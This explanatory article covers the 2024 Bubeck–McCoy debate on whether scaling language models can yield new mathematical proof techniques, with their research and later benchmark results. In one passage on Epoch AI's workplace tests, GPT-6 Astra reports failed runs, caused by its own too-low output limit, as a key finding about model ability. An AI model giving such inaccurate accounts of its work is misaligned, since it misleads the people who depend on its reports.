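# The Bubeck–McCoy debate on whether scaling language models leads to general intelligence

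## The motion, the speakers and the vote

Sébastien Bubeck and Tom McCoy publicly debated the limits of large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, on 5 December 2024 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California. The debate was titled "Sparks versus embers". Bubeck, a mathematician and AI researcher at OpenAI, spoke for the motion that current ways of improving these models were enough to produce the new ideas needed to solve famous open problems in mathematics. McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale University, spoke against it. The motion was part of a wider dispute over whether making language models larger leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across most subjects.

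### Language models, scaling and P versus NP

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. At each step of training, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually follows. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.1 when the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. This task is next-word prediction, or autoregression, and engineers call the stage pre-training. To write, the finished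 model picks a next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further with reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a problem and the training program rewards the good ones. Through this training, it learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, three months before the debate.

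The motion's example, P versus NP, is the best-known open question in theoretical computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the set of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a network of 100 people contains a clique of ten, meaning ten people who all know one another. Checking a proposed clique takes 45 look-ups, one for each pair, but finding one by brute force could mean going through about 17 trillion groups, and that number rises steeply as the network and the clique grow together. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most experts expect that some are not, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

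The conjecture that P ≠ NP is a claim about every possible algorithm, which makes it so hard to prove. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), illustrates this with a joke recipe for finding cliques. It writes the network as a table of ones and zeros, computes the table's eigenvalues (a list of numbers that matrix algebra extracts from it), and reports a clique of size k whenever two eigenvalues at prime-numbered places in the list differ by more than 1/k. The recipe is nonsense, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to establish that it fails, along with infinitely many other recipes, some of which may look nothing like a search.

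### The event

The debate was part of the workshop "Unknown Futures of Generalization". In machine learning, generalisation is what a model can do beyond the examples in its training data. *Debate: Sparks versus embers* (2024), the Simons Institute's programme text, gives the aim as probing the unknown limits of generalisation in current LLMs. Anil Ananthaswamy, the institute's journalist in residence, moderated. The formal part had a strict format, and an open discussion followed with the audience and two discussants, Pavel Izmailov of the AI company Anthropic and Ankur Moitra of MIT.

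The debate's title draws on the titles of two 2023 papers. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", with Bubeck as lead author, uses "sparks" to mean signs of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. "Embers of Autoregression", with McCoy as lead author, uses "embers" to mean patterns of success and error that persist in a model from its training in next-word prediction.

Bubeck had worked for years on optimisation and the theory of machine learning, and had been a professor at Princeton. He did the "Sparks" work at Microsoft, where he was vice president for AI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). By the time of the debate he had moved to OpenAI, the affiliation given in the programme. McCoy has a doctorate in cognitive science, and his main post is in a linguistics department. His curriculum vitae (McCoy, 2026) lists the debate and a talk at the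 same workshop on the same day.

The institute put a video of the debate online, but nobody seems to have published a written account of the exchange. The closest thing on McCoy's side is the abstract of that day's talk, *Understanding the abilities of AI systems*. In it, McCoy (2024) asked how far the abilities of LLMs rest on shallow rules of thumb and how far on deeper abstractions, and proposed to find out by comparing what a model can do with what was in its training data. LLMs often write well-formed sentences whose structure never occurred in that data, but they fail at some simple-looking procedures, such as decoding an easy cipher, and the statistics of the training text explain much of the pattern in their errors. The abstract doesn't discuss proofs or make a forecast about mathematics. Apart from the video, the only source for Bubeck's side is what he later recalled of the day,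 mostly the vote.

### Three conditions in one sentence

The motion was that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques" of the sort "needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures such as p!=np" ("!=" is programmers' notation for "does not equal"). For the motion to hold, the conjectures must be major, the proof techniques must be new, and current scaling methods must be enough. Bubeck had to defend all three conditions, so McCoy could rebut the motion by refuting any one.

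The word "major" excludes most open problems. Mathematics has thousands of unanswered questions, many of which have stayed open because few people tried them. Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician of the last century, left a great many, about a thousand of which are tracked on one website. Bubeck has remarked that not all of them were interesting. Fortnow, in the same post on Computational Complexity, sees a huge chasm between Erdős's conjectures in combinatorics and the Millennium Prize problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The motion's "such as" makes P versus NP, one of those seven, only an example, but a model would still have to solve a problem of comparable importance.

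"New" is harder to define. A model might settle a famous conjecture by finding a counterexample or by combining two known results for the first time. Either would be a real achievement but might not count as a new proof technique. P versus NP is a well-chosen example because complexity theorists have proved since the 1970s that whole families of known methods cannot settle it. For other problems, the distinction is less clear. Much of what mathematicians come to call a new technique is a new combination of existing ideas, and they tend to agree on the label only after others have used the technique. The wording is also lenient in one respect, because it requires the model to generate the technique but allows a human to finish the proof.

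The condition that current scaling is "sufficient" applies only to the methods in use in December 2024. A proof of P ≠ NP the following year by a system built in some quite different way would not have supported the motion. A good deal therefore depends on what counted as "current LLM scaling methodology", and the meaning of that phrase was unusually unsettled at the time. It could mean only pre-training with more text, bigger networks and more computing power, or it could cover whatever the leading companies were then scaling up, including the reinforcement learning behind o1.

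People in the industry were arguing over the narrow version that season. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reported that Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a San Francisco conference that "we've hit a wall on pre-training". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagreed. Newcomer's *The great AI wall debate* (2024), published the day Bubeck and McCoy met, discussed their disagreement. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #90: The Wall*, thought both sides had a point because pure scaling was running out, but progress remained rapid as companies found other ways to improve their models, starting with o1.

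Both speakers knew about reasoning models. Two days before the debate, Bubeck's employer, OpenAI, had hosted an online conversation with the mathematician Terence Tao about what such models might do for mathematical research. McCoy and his co-authors had already written a paper testing whether o1 still showed embers of autoregression. The programme's stated interest in "current LLMs" would also cover a model that had been out for three months. But Bubeck remembers the question as whether scaling alone would be enough, a framing he has since called wrong. The text written before the debate is probably a better guide to what the organisers meant, though it can't show how each voter understood it.

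A motion about proofs is also not a claim about general intelligence. Very few people have invented a technique that settled a famous conjecture, so a model could match people in most subjects and still not do what the motion describes. A model might also invent such a technique and be poor at work where answers are harder to check. Bubeck does see a connection. He thinks a long proof demands sustained, consistent thought because one wrong step invalidates it, and he hopes that a model that learns to catch its own mistakes in mathematics will also catch them in other subjects. Success in mathematics cannot confirm this without evidence from those other subjects.

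On 2 April 2025, Ananthaswamy moderated a separate panel at the Simons Institute, *The Move Toward AGI*. According to the notice in Funcheap's *Why Large Language Models Surprised Almost Everyone, and What's Coming Next*, the panel's topics included whether LLMs are enough for AGI and, if not, what might be missing.

### The vote

In April 2026 Bubeck said in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an episode of OpenAI's podcast, that he had taken part in a workshop debate a year and a half earlier. The debate, held among fellow mathematicians, was about whether scaling LLMs would help to resolve major open problems. He said the organisers polled the room at the start, and recalled, "I think it was like 80% said no". By the end of the hour, he said, it was "more like 50-50".

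Bubeck did not name the event, but it was very likely the Simons debate. The subject fits closely, and the date fits fairly well, since December 2024 was sixteen months before the podcast. Bubeck also said that only eight months after the debate, models were starting to do research-level mathematics. Counting from December 2024 gives August 2025, and he and his fellow guest Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who had also joined OpenAI, both put the turning point in the middle of that year. Bubeck took part in another debate with an audience vote, against the linguist Emily Bender in 2025. The Computer History Museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* describes that one as a debate about whether chatbots understand anything, not about mathematics. The vote figures are less reliable, because they are round numbers that one of the two contestants gave from memory on his employer's podcast, and the programme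 contains no mention of a poll.

If the figures are roughly correct, and if the poll offered only yes and no, Bubeck won over about 30 per cent of the audience, including at least three in every eight of those who initially opposed him. Many formal debates award victory to the side that increases its vote the most. He won easily by that rule, though the institute's programme gives no rule for deciding the winner.

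The initial scepticism was well founded. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. The AI systems of the day solved less than 2 per cent of them. Ivan Eric (2024), who shared the news in a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, said they could not do any of the sample problems and found even 2 per cent impressive. These problems had known answers, and solving them was still far short of proving an open conjecture. Models also failed at simpler tasks. Ryu recalls that in early 2025 the models he tried still could not split the costs of a camping trip with 17 purchases, or find a good hour for a call between Korea, Paris and California.

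The percentage makes the meaning of a "no" vote seem clearer than it is. Bubeck says the 80 per cent thought it impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* repeated that version, left out the second poll, and changed "major open problems" to "open research problems", a much easier standard to meet. But the motion, if that is what the room voted on, was only that current methods were enough. Someone who expected AI to prove great theorems within a few years, by means nobody had yet invented, should have voted no. So should someone who expected LLMs to settle major conjectures with techniques already in the textbooks. Neither would have been surprised by a machine that did good mathematics eight months later.

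## Bubeck's case that scale produces general intelligence

From early 2023, Bubeck argued that a network trained only to predict the next word could acquire general intelligence if the network and its training data were large enough. He and his colleagues at Microsoft had tested GPT-4 for months before its release, and in their "Sparks" paper they called it an early, incomplete version of an AGI system. In an interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, recorded in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Bubeck explained how he thought training could have produced such a system.

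### Why predicting words might take intelligence

Bubeck's argument starts from a point most researchers accept about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Given enough data, such a network learns structure that nobody pointed out to it. His example is the image-recognition networks of the early 2010s, which researchers trained to sort photographs into categories such as cats, dogs and cars. Nobody told the networks to look for edges, but their first few layers learned to detect them because edges combine into the shapes that make up an image.

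Bubeck then applies this to text. GPT-4's training data was enormous and extremely varied. A network could lower its penalty a little on each kind of writing by learning the usual phrases, but to do well on all kinds at once, it would have to learn what they have in common. For instance, predicting the last number in a worked sum is easiest for a network that can add. Bubeck proposes that intelligence is the only structure unifying such varied data, so the network had to become intelligent to make sense of it.

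Bubeck argued that scale matters because new abilities seem to appear as networks and data grow, a pattern he calls emergence. In a series of Google models he cited, the one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could handle language and a little arithmetic, the one with 60 billion could also translate, and the one with 500 billion could explain jokes.

Bubeck called his conclusion "kind of a crazy sentence" and a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check. Its weakest word is "only", because a network with hundreds of billions of parameters might also predict varied text well by storing a vast number of separate, partial regularities. It would then do well where its training text was plentiful and badly where it was scarce, which is roughly the pattern McCoy found with ciphers. The edge detectors don't help to choose between these possibilities. The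 old image networks had found structure in images, but Bubeck himself said they never really got the concept of a cat, since a tiny change to a picture could completely change their answer. If the result was different for text, the size and variety of the data must have made the difference, and he had an experiment to support this.

### Equations plus Wikipedia

Suppose the goal is a network that solves the systems of linear equations taught in middle school, such as x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. Adding the two equations eliminates y and leaves 2x = 6, so x is 3 and y is 2. The same method reduces a system with three variables to one with two, and a system with four to one with three. Learning the method therefore lets someone solve systems with any number of variables, which memorising a routine for three would not.

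Bubeck's network A is trained in the traditional way, only on equations, because it will have to solve equations. Network B is trained on the same equations and all of Wikipedia. Bubeck says network B does much better, even though it has far more to learn. After training on systems with three variables, network A can solve new systems with three variables but fails on four or five, while network B can solve those too.

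Bubeck thinks the variety of the text forced network B to develop more general components, which it could then combine to solve equations. He rejects the obvious explanation, that the network learned to do this from the Wikipedia article on linear equations.

Bubeck attributed the example to a Microsoft project called LEGO, short for "Learning Equality and Group Operations". He co-wrote the published study, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), but it describes a different task. A network has to follow a chain of statements, such as a = 1, b = −a, c = −b, and work out the value of the last variable. The researchers varied the length of the chains between training and testing, and found that earlier training on seemingly unrelated language tasks helped.

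Zhang and colleagues' explanation for this is more modest than the one in the interview. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, contain attention heads, which select which other parts of a text to draw on at each point. The researchers traced the benefit of the language training to certain structured patterns of attention. They also found a pattern that links each symbol to its other appearances in the text. This helps with chains of equations, because finding the value of a in "b = −a" means looking up where a appeared before. It would also help with ordinary prose, where names recur. This is good evidence for half of Bubeck's claim, that varied data can teach a network reusable parts. But looking up earlier mentions of a symbol is far less than intelligence, and the experiment can't show that enough such parts add up to it.

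### The unicorn and the problem of secret data

Bubeck compared GPT-4 to a waterfall, which is too turbulent to teach anyone the physics of water, so he wanted small, controlled experiments like LEGO. His evidence that GPT-4 was intelligent came from using it. He and his colleagues first gave it mathematical puzzles and poems to analyse, but whenever it answered well, they wondered whether the answer was already on the internet. Then he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in mathematical papers with typed commands. The drawing was imperfect and rather abstract, but the horn, tail and legs were in the right places. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and he said that further experiments confirmed the model had drawn it by itself. He concluded that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is.

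GPT-4 also passed mock job interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta. On the Amazon interview, it beat every human user of the website that offered the test. Bubeck warned against the headline that Amazon could now hire it, because a test written for people does not check for abilities that all people have, such as remembering the previous day, which GPT-4 could not do.

Bubeck trusted the standard benchmarks even less. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, and the training data might have included the benchmark questions. Google's benchmark suite BIG-bench contained a hidden code meant to reveal this kind of leak, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Other tests, including the medical licensing exam and the bar exam, had become too easy for it. Many interesting tasks also have no single right answer. A film review that differs from the one in the answer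 key may be the better review. Bubeck preferred to ask difficult, creative questions whose answers were not online, and then continue the conversation.

Within a day of the paper's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that it was not science. Microsoft and OpenAI had revealed nothing about the training data, so nobody else could test the claim that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence. There were already reports that the data included test material, and OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to it, so new test questions might soon end up there too. Marcus argued elsewhere that nobody can explain the model's successes or predict its failures without knowing the data. Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quoted Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, who thought the paper presented interesting phenomena but followed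 them with "some really over-the-top claims".

Bubeck agreed with part of this. He had said himself that training data and test data could no longer be separated, and he used the unicorn drawing to get around that problem. The drawing is good evidence that the model didn't copy a whole answer, but weaker evidence that it didn't already have most of the pieces, since its training data probably included many TikZ drawings of other things and many descriptions of unicorns. The secrecy made it impossible to measure how far GPT-4 had to go beyond them. One drawing, remembered because it was impressive, is also little evidence of how often the model would have failed at similar requests.

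Bubeck might reply that scientists mostly combine existing ideas. On OpenAI's podcast in 2026, he said it was still an open question whether recombination and a bit of thinking could extend human knowledge without limit. People usually cite relativity as a counterexample, but he was not sure that even relativity was one.

In October 2025, Bubeck announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean new proofs, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, called the "Sparks" paper oversold as well. Bubeck replied that he had been excited about how such tools help researchers find and connect what is already known.

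### The limits Bubeck granted

In the 2023 interview, Bubeck talked at length about what GPT-4 could not do. His favourite demonstration used a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. He would ask the model to change one digit to alter the total in a certain way. For example, changing the 3 to a 4 gives 595. Finding the right digit means trying several changes and comparing the results before answering, but GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text from which it predicted its next words, and it made further mistakes justifying the first one.

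Bubeck attributed the lack of planning to the model writing one word at a time. He thought next-word prediction might be a perfectly good way to train an intelligent network, but that the network would have to write somewhat differently to plan and revisit its mistakes. Asking GPT-4 to print each step of a calculation already improved its accuracy a little, and OpenAI's o1 took this approach much further eighteen months later. If the "current methodology" in the 2024 motion included o1, Bubeck was defending methods that already went beyond GPT-4's in the direction he had said was necessary.

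GPT-4 also invented facts. When asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could catch invented facts in a summary by checking it against the original, but nobody knew how to prevent them when there was no text to check against. Bubeck said it was an open question whether this was a fatal flaw in LLMs.

Bubeck thought GPT-4 fell short of full AGI because it had no memory and couldn't learn. Every session started from nothing, so a user who had taught the model a new tool had to explain it again the next time. His standard was otherwise fairly undemanding. A generally intelligent system had to understand and reason about any topic, use tools, and interact with people and its surroundings. It didn't need a body, and it didn't have to cope with every environment or act optimally, since people do neither. He could therefore see general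 intelligence in GPT-4 even though it made elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers.

Engineers have since found ways around the memory problem. Ryu said on the OpenAI podcast that Codex, the company's coding agent, periodically condenses its earlier conversation so that it can continue a long job. Learning from experience looks harder to solve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and found little sign that they improved through their mistakes. This suggests that models still lacked part of what Bubeck found missing in 2023.

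### Theorems nobody has proved

The most important limit for the later debate was that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove. Bubeck called this a very clear frontier and said that crossing it would be an unambiguous demonstration. A new theorem avoids most of the problems with the unicorn example. The model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found, although someone has to check that no forgotten paper contains one. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on whether it impresses the reader. In 2023 Bubeck thought it plausible but not certain that AI would prove such theorems, and it has since done so.

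He also doubted that the training methods of the time would produce general intelligence. He saw a "fundamental limitation" in them, which would matter most when someone asked a model to discover new facts. He suggested going beyond more text and bigger networks by connecting the model to a simulator during training, so that it could run experiments and produce its own data, much as an infant does by playing with a ball.

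Bubeck then imagined a proof that would pass the test and still leave people unsatisfied. Suppose GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open at the time. The proof is in Lean, so a computer can verify every step, but no person can understand the concepts it introduces. Bubeck supposed that the hypothesis would then be proved, but wondered whether this was what anyone had wanted, because mathematics is also a language between people. The motion in Berkeley did not require that people understand the proof. By March 2025, Bubeck had taken a firmer view. According to the Computer History Museum, he said that people would not accept mathematical breakthroughs by LLMs until people could fully grasp them.

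He said this in his debate with Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that produces plausible language without understanding it. Bender argued that LLMs learn only from the form of words, and that a chatbot's answers make sense because readers make sense of them. She said that anyone who claimed more needed extraordinary evidence, including open access to the training data. Bubeck answered that understanding is in the eye of the beholder and that benchmarks can't reveal it. He said the way to judge is to interact with a model and probe how deep it can go. He ended by saying that LLMs were both parrot and spark, on a continuum where the balance was shifting.

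That is more cautious than his position on the unicorn, and it's harder to refute, because he can attribute any failure to the parrot and any success to the spark. It also relies on conversation, the kind of evidence most vulnerable to Bender's objection that readers tend to find meaning they have supplied themselves. A computer-checked proof doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason for Bubeck to emphasize mathematics so heavily.

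### From mathematics to other work

Mathematics matters to Bubeck's wider case because he hopes that the habit of catching mistakes will carry over to other subjects. He compared this with the reason for teaching mathematics to people, most of whom will never prove a theorem. Long proofs would teach the habit because uncorrected errors accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and nothing corrects the errors, a proof of 100 steps is sound about 37 per cent of the time, and a proof of 500 steps less than 1 per cent. A model that reliably completes long proofs must therefore make very few mistakes or catch them, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had defended its mistakes.

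On the OpenAI podcast, Bubeck also argued that the company's training techniques were general, so he fully expected the same progress in all the sciences, where it was harder to measure. He measured progress in "AGI time", the longest stretch of human thinking a model can imitate. In four years this had grown from seconds to minutes, then hours, then days or about a week. If the trend continued, he thought, within a year or two models would be able to do more or less everything human researchers do.

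OpenAI's models make a fair test, since few have been better at mathematics. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, from a family of tests meant to measure progress towards AGI. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that it set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is similarly uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on a test covering eleven fields, including biology, law and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

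Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the institute could safely hand the task over. In October GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could propose promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that the staff could act on. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even after seeing many examples of the institute's style, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one. The institute had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually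 got it right at the first attempt.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This bears directly on Bubeck's argument because a habit of checking every step ought to catch such a mistake, and GPT-6 Astra missed it despite its record score in mathematics.

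In the next round, in November, Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of benchmarks.

These results count against a strong version of Bubeck's claim, that a model that masters proofs also gains reliable judgement, but some ability may still carry over. The tasks come from a single employer, and work that meets 65 per cent of a professional standard can still help someone who can correct the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did 15.8 per cent of paid freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system when the benchmark was released. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,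 defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, with important gaps.

Passing all of Epoch's tasks would not prove Bubeck right about the cause of a model's ability, because the model might have learned office work from training on office work. To test his explanation, researchers would need something like his experiment with the equations. They would give the same jobs to two models that were identical except that only one had trained on mathematics.

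## McCoy's case that training leaves lasting limits

Bubeck judged GPT-4 mostly by giving it tasks that people find hard. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead used the model's training to predict which tasks would be hard for it. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Biologists have long reasoned in the same way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this. A trait that evolved for one purpose can also cause trouble in a new setting. For example, people get back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs.

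LLMs learn by predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and his colleagues therefore expected them to do better when a task or an answer is common in that text than when it is rare, even if its frequency doesn't affect which answer is right.

### One cipher, two shifts

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". With a shift of 2, it becomes "uvca" (the y wraps round to a). A reader decodes "uvca" by counting back two places from each letter. Anyone who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 2, and will probably find it easier because there is less counting.

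The cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is about 60 times as common on the internet as the one that shifts each letter by 2, since forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 decoded about half of the ordinary sentences written with a shift of 13, but only 2 per cent of those with a shift of 2. Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" encoded with a shift of 2, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Shifts of 1 and 3 are both common in explanations of how ciphers work, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

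### Why common text wins

McCoy and his colleagues derived their predictions from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the likeliest output for a given input is looking for the output with the highest P(output | input), the probability of that output given that input. Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect the choice. The model therefore has to maximise P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well an answer fits the coded message. The second, the prior, measures how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the message.

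In a cipher, the likelihood alone should determine the answer, because it is zero for every answer except the right one. But a network estimates the likelihood from examples, and its estimate is seldom exact. Suppose a message coded with a shift of 13 contains "punagrq", which decodes to "chanted", in a sentence about names chanted for security reasons. "Changed" would be "punatrq", one letter different. If the network puts the likelihood at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", its estimates are almost perfect. But if "changed" is a hundred times as probable in that sentence, multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the network writes "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake. With these numbers, the network would answer correctly only if it put the likelihood of "changed" below 0.009.

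The derivation describes the problem an LLM has to solve and makes no claim that the network multiplies these two numbers. It gives three predictions:

- **Output probability.** A model will do better when the correct answer is probable text, because any doubt about the likelihood lets the prior count.
- **Task probability.** A model will do better on common tasks, because it has seen more examples of them and estimates the likelihood more accurately.
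- **Input probability.** A model will sometimes do better when the question is probable text, but the effect will be weaker, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones.

When the likelihood is very poor, the prior should determine the output almost completely. GPT-4 decoded a message about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

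### Eleven tasks

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them solvable by a short, exact procedure. To vary the output probability, they took 100 sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of those sentences to make a third, mostly nonsensical set. Sentence length stayed the same across the three sets, so longer answers could not explain lower scores.

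These were some of GPT-4's scores in 2023:

| Task | Easier version | Score | Harder version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled sentence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled sentence | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled sentence | 28% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
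| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Multiply and add | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | A similar, rare formula | 0% |

The sorting test used numbers as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82 and 80 per cent. It also spelled 99.9 per cent of a list of words correctly, so its failures on the letter puzzles were not due to an inability to tell which letters a word contained.

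Input probability mattered much less, as predicted. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the expanded version that McCoy, Yao and colleagues published in PNAS in October 2024, found a large effect in only one task, giving the birthdays of public figures. A model can't work out a birthday, so the person must appear in its training data. The expanded version also added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Gemini could not decode the ciphers at all, but the other two did best on the 13-letter shift. Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

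There is strong evidence that probability affected these models, but weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular caused this effect, since McCoy and colleagues expected a similar one in any system that models the distribution of text. People are also better at tasks they have practised and at reading probable sentences. The researchers suspected that people are less affected, because they can hold an explicit rule in mind, but they did not give people the same tests.

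### What reasoning changed

One obvious remedy is to make the model show its working. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode single words in a shift cipher one letter at a time. Its average score over all the shifts rose from near zero to 32 per cent, but still ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. The pattern of mistakes was partly what careless reasoning would produce, with errors growing more common as each letter needed more counting, and less common again for shifts above 20, where counting forwards is shorter. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting but is also the most familiar.

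When the same researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. It could therefore do every operation the cipher required, but still failed when the answer was an unlikely string of letters.

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of McCoy's case because OpenAI had trained it specifically to reason. In October 2024, two months before the debate, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported results for an early version. On the original tests, the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100 per cent of the time and from second letters 99.9 per cent. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all began with i.

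The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1 scored 92 per cent when the answer was most probable and 47 per cent when it was least probable. It also tended to write more "thinking tokens", the pieces of words in its hidden chain of thought, when the answer was improbable. On two of the five pairs of tasks, ciphers and acronyms, it wrote far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, even though it scored about the same on both.

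Later tests mostly show the easier half of the problem disappearing. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on all 25 shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44 per cent and GPT-4o 80 per cent, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 94 to 98 per cent, depending on how long it was allowed to think. An average of 98 per cent leaves little room for a large gap between common and rare shifts. But all the answers were high-probability words, so the test can't show whether o3-mini would have done worse when the answer was nonsense.

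Counting has also improved. *Embers* found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the answer was a common number, such as 30, than a rarer one, such as 29. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models answered 80.3 per cent of letter-counting questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with extensive reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way, though the test had only five different questions.

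In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) isolated the prior by giving small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would have treated all shifts as equally likely. Each model clearly preferred some shifts. This confirms that small models have built-in preferences, but leaves open how much they matter in a large reasoning model with good evidence. The o1 study still seems to be the latest direct test of output probability on a leading model.

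### McCoy's later view

McCoy's more recent work suggests that he thinks LLMs do more than imitate. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argued that modern networks combine familiar ideas in new ways about as well as people do, when researchers hold both to the same standard. About 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data had. The paper still cited the *Embers* results as evidence that training statistics can interfere with systematic reasoning, but added that people have similar weaknesses.

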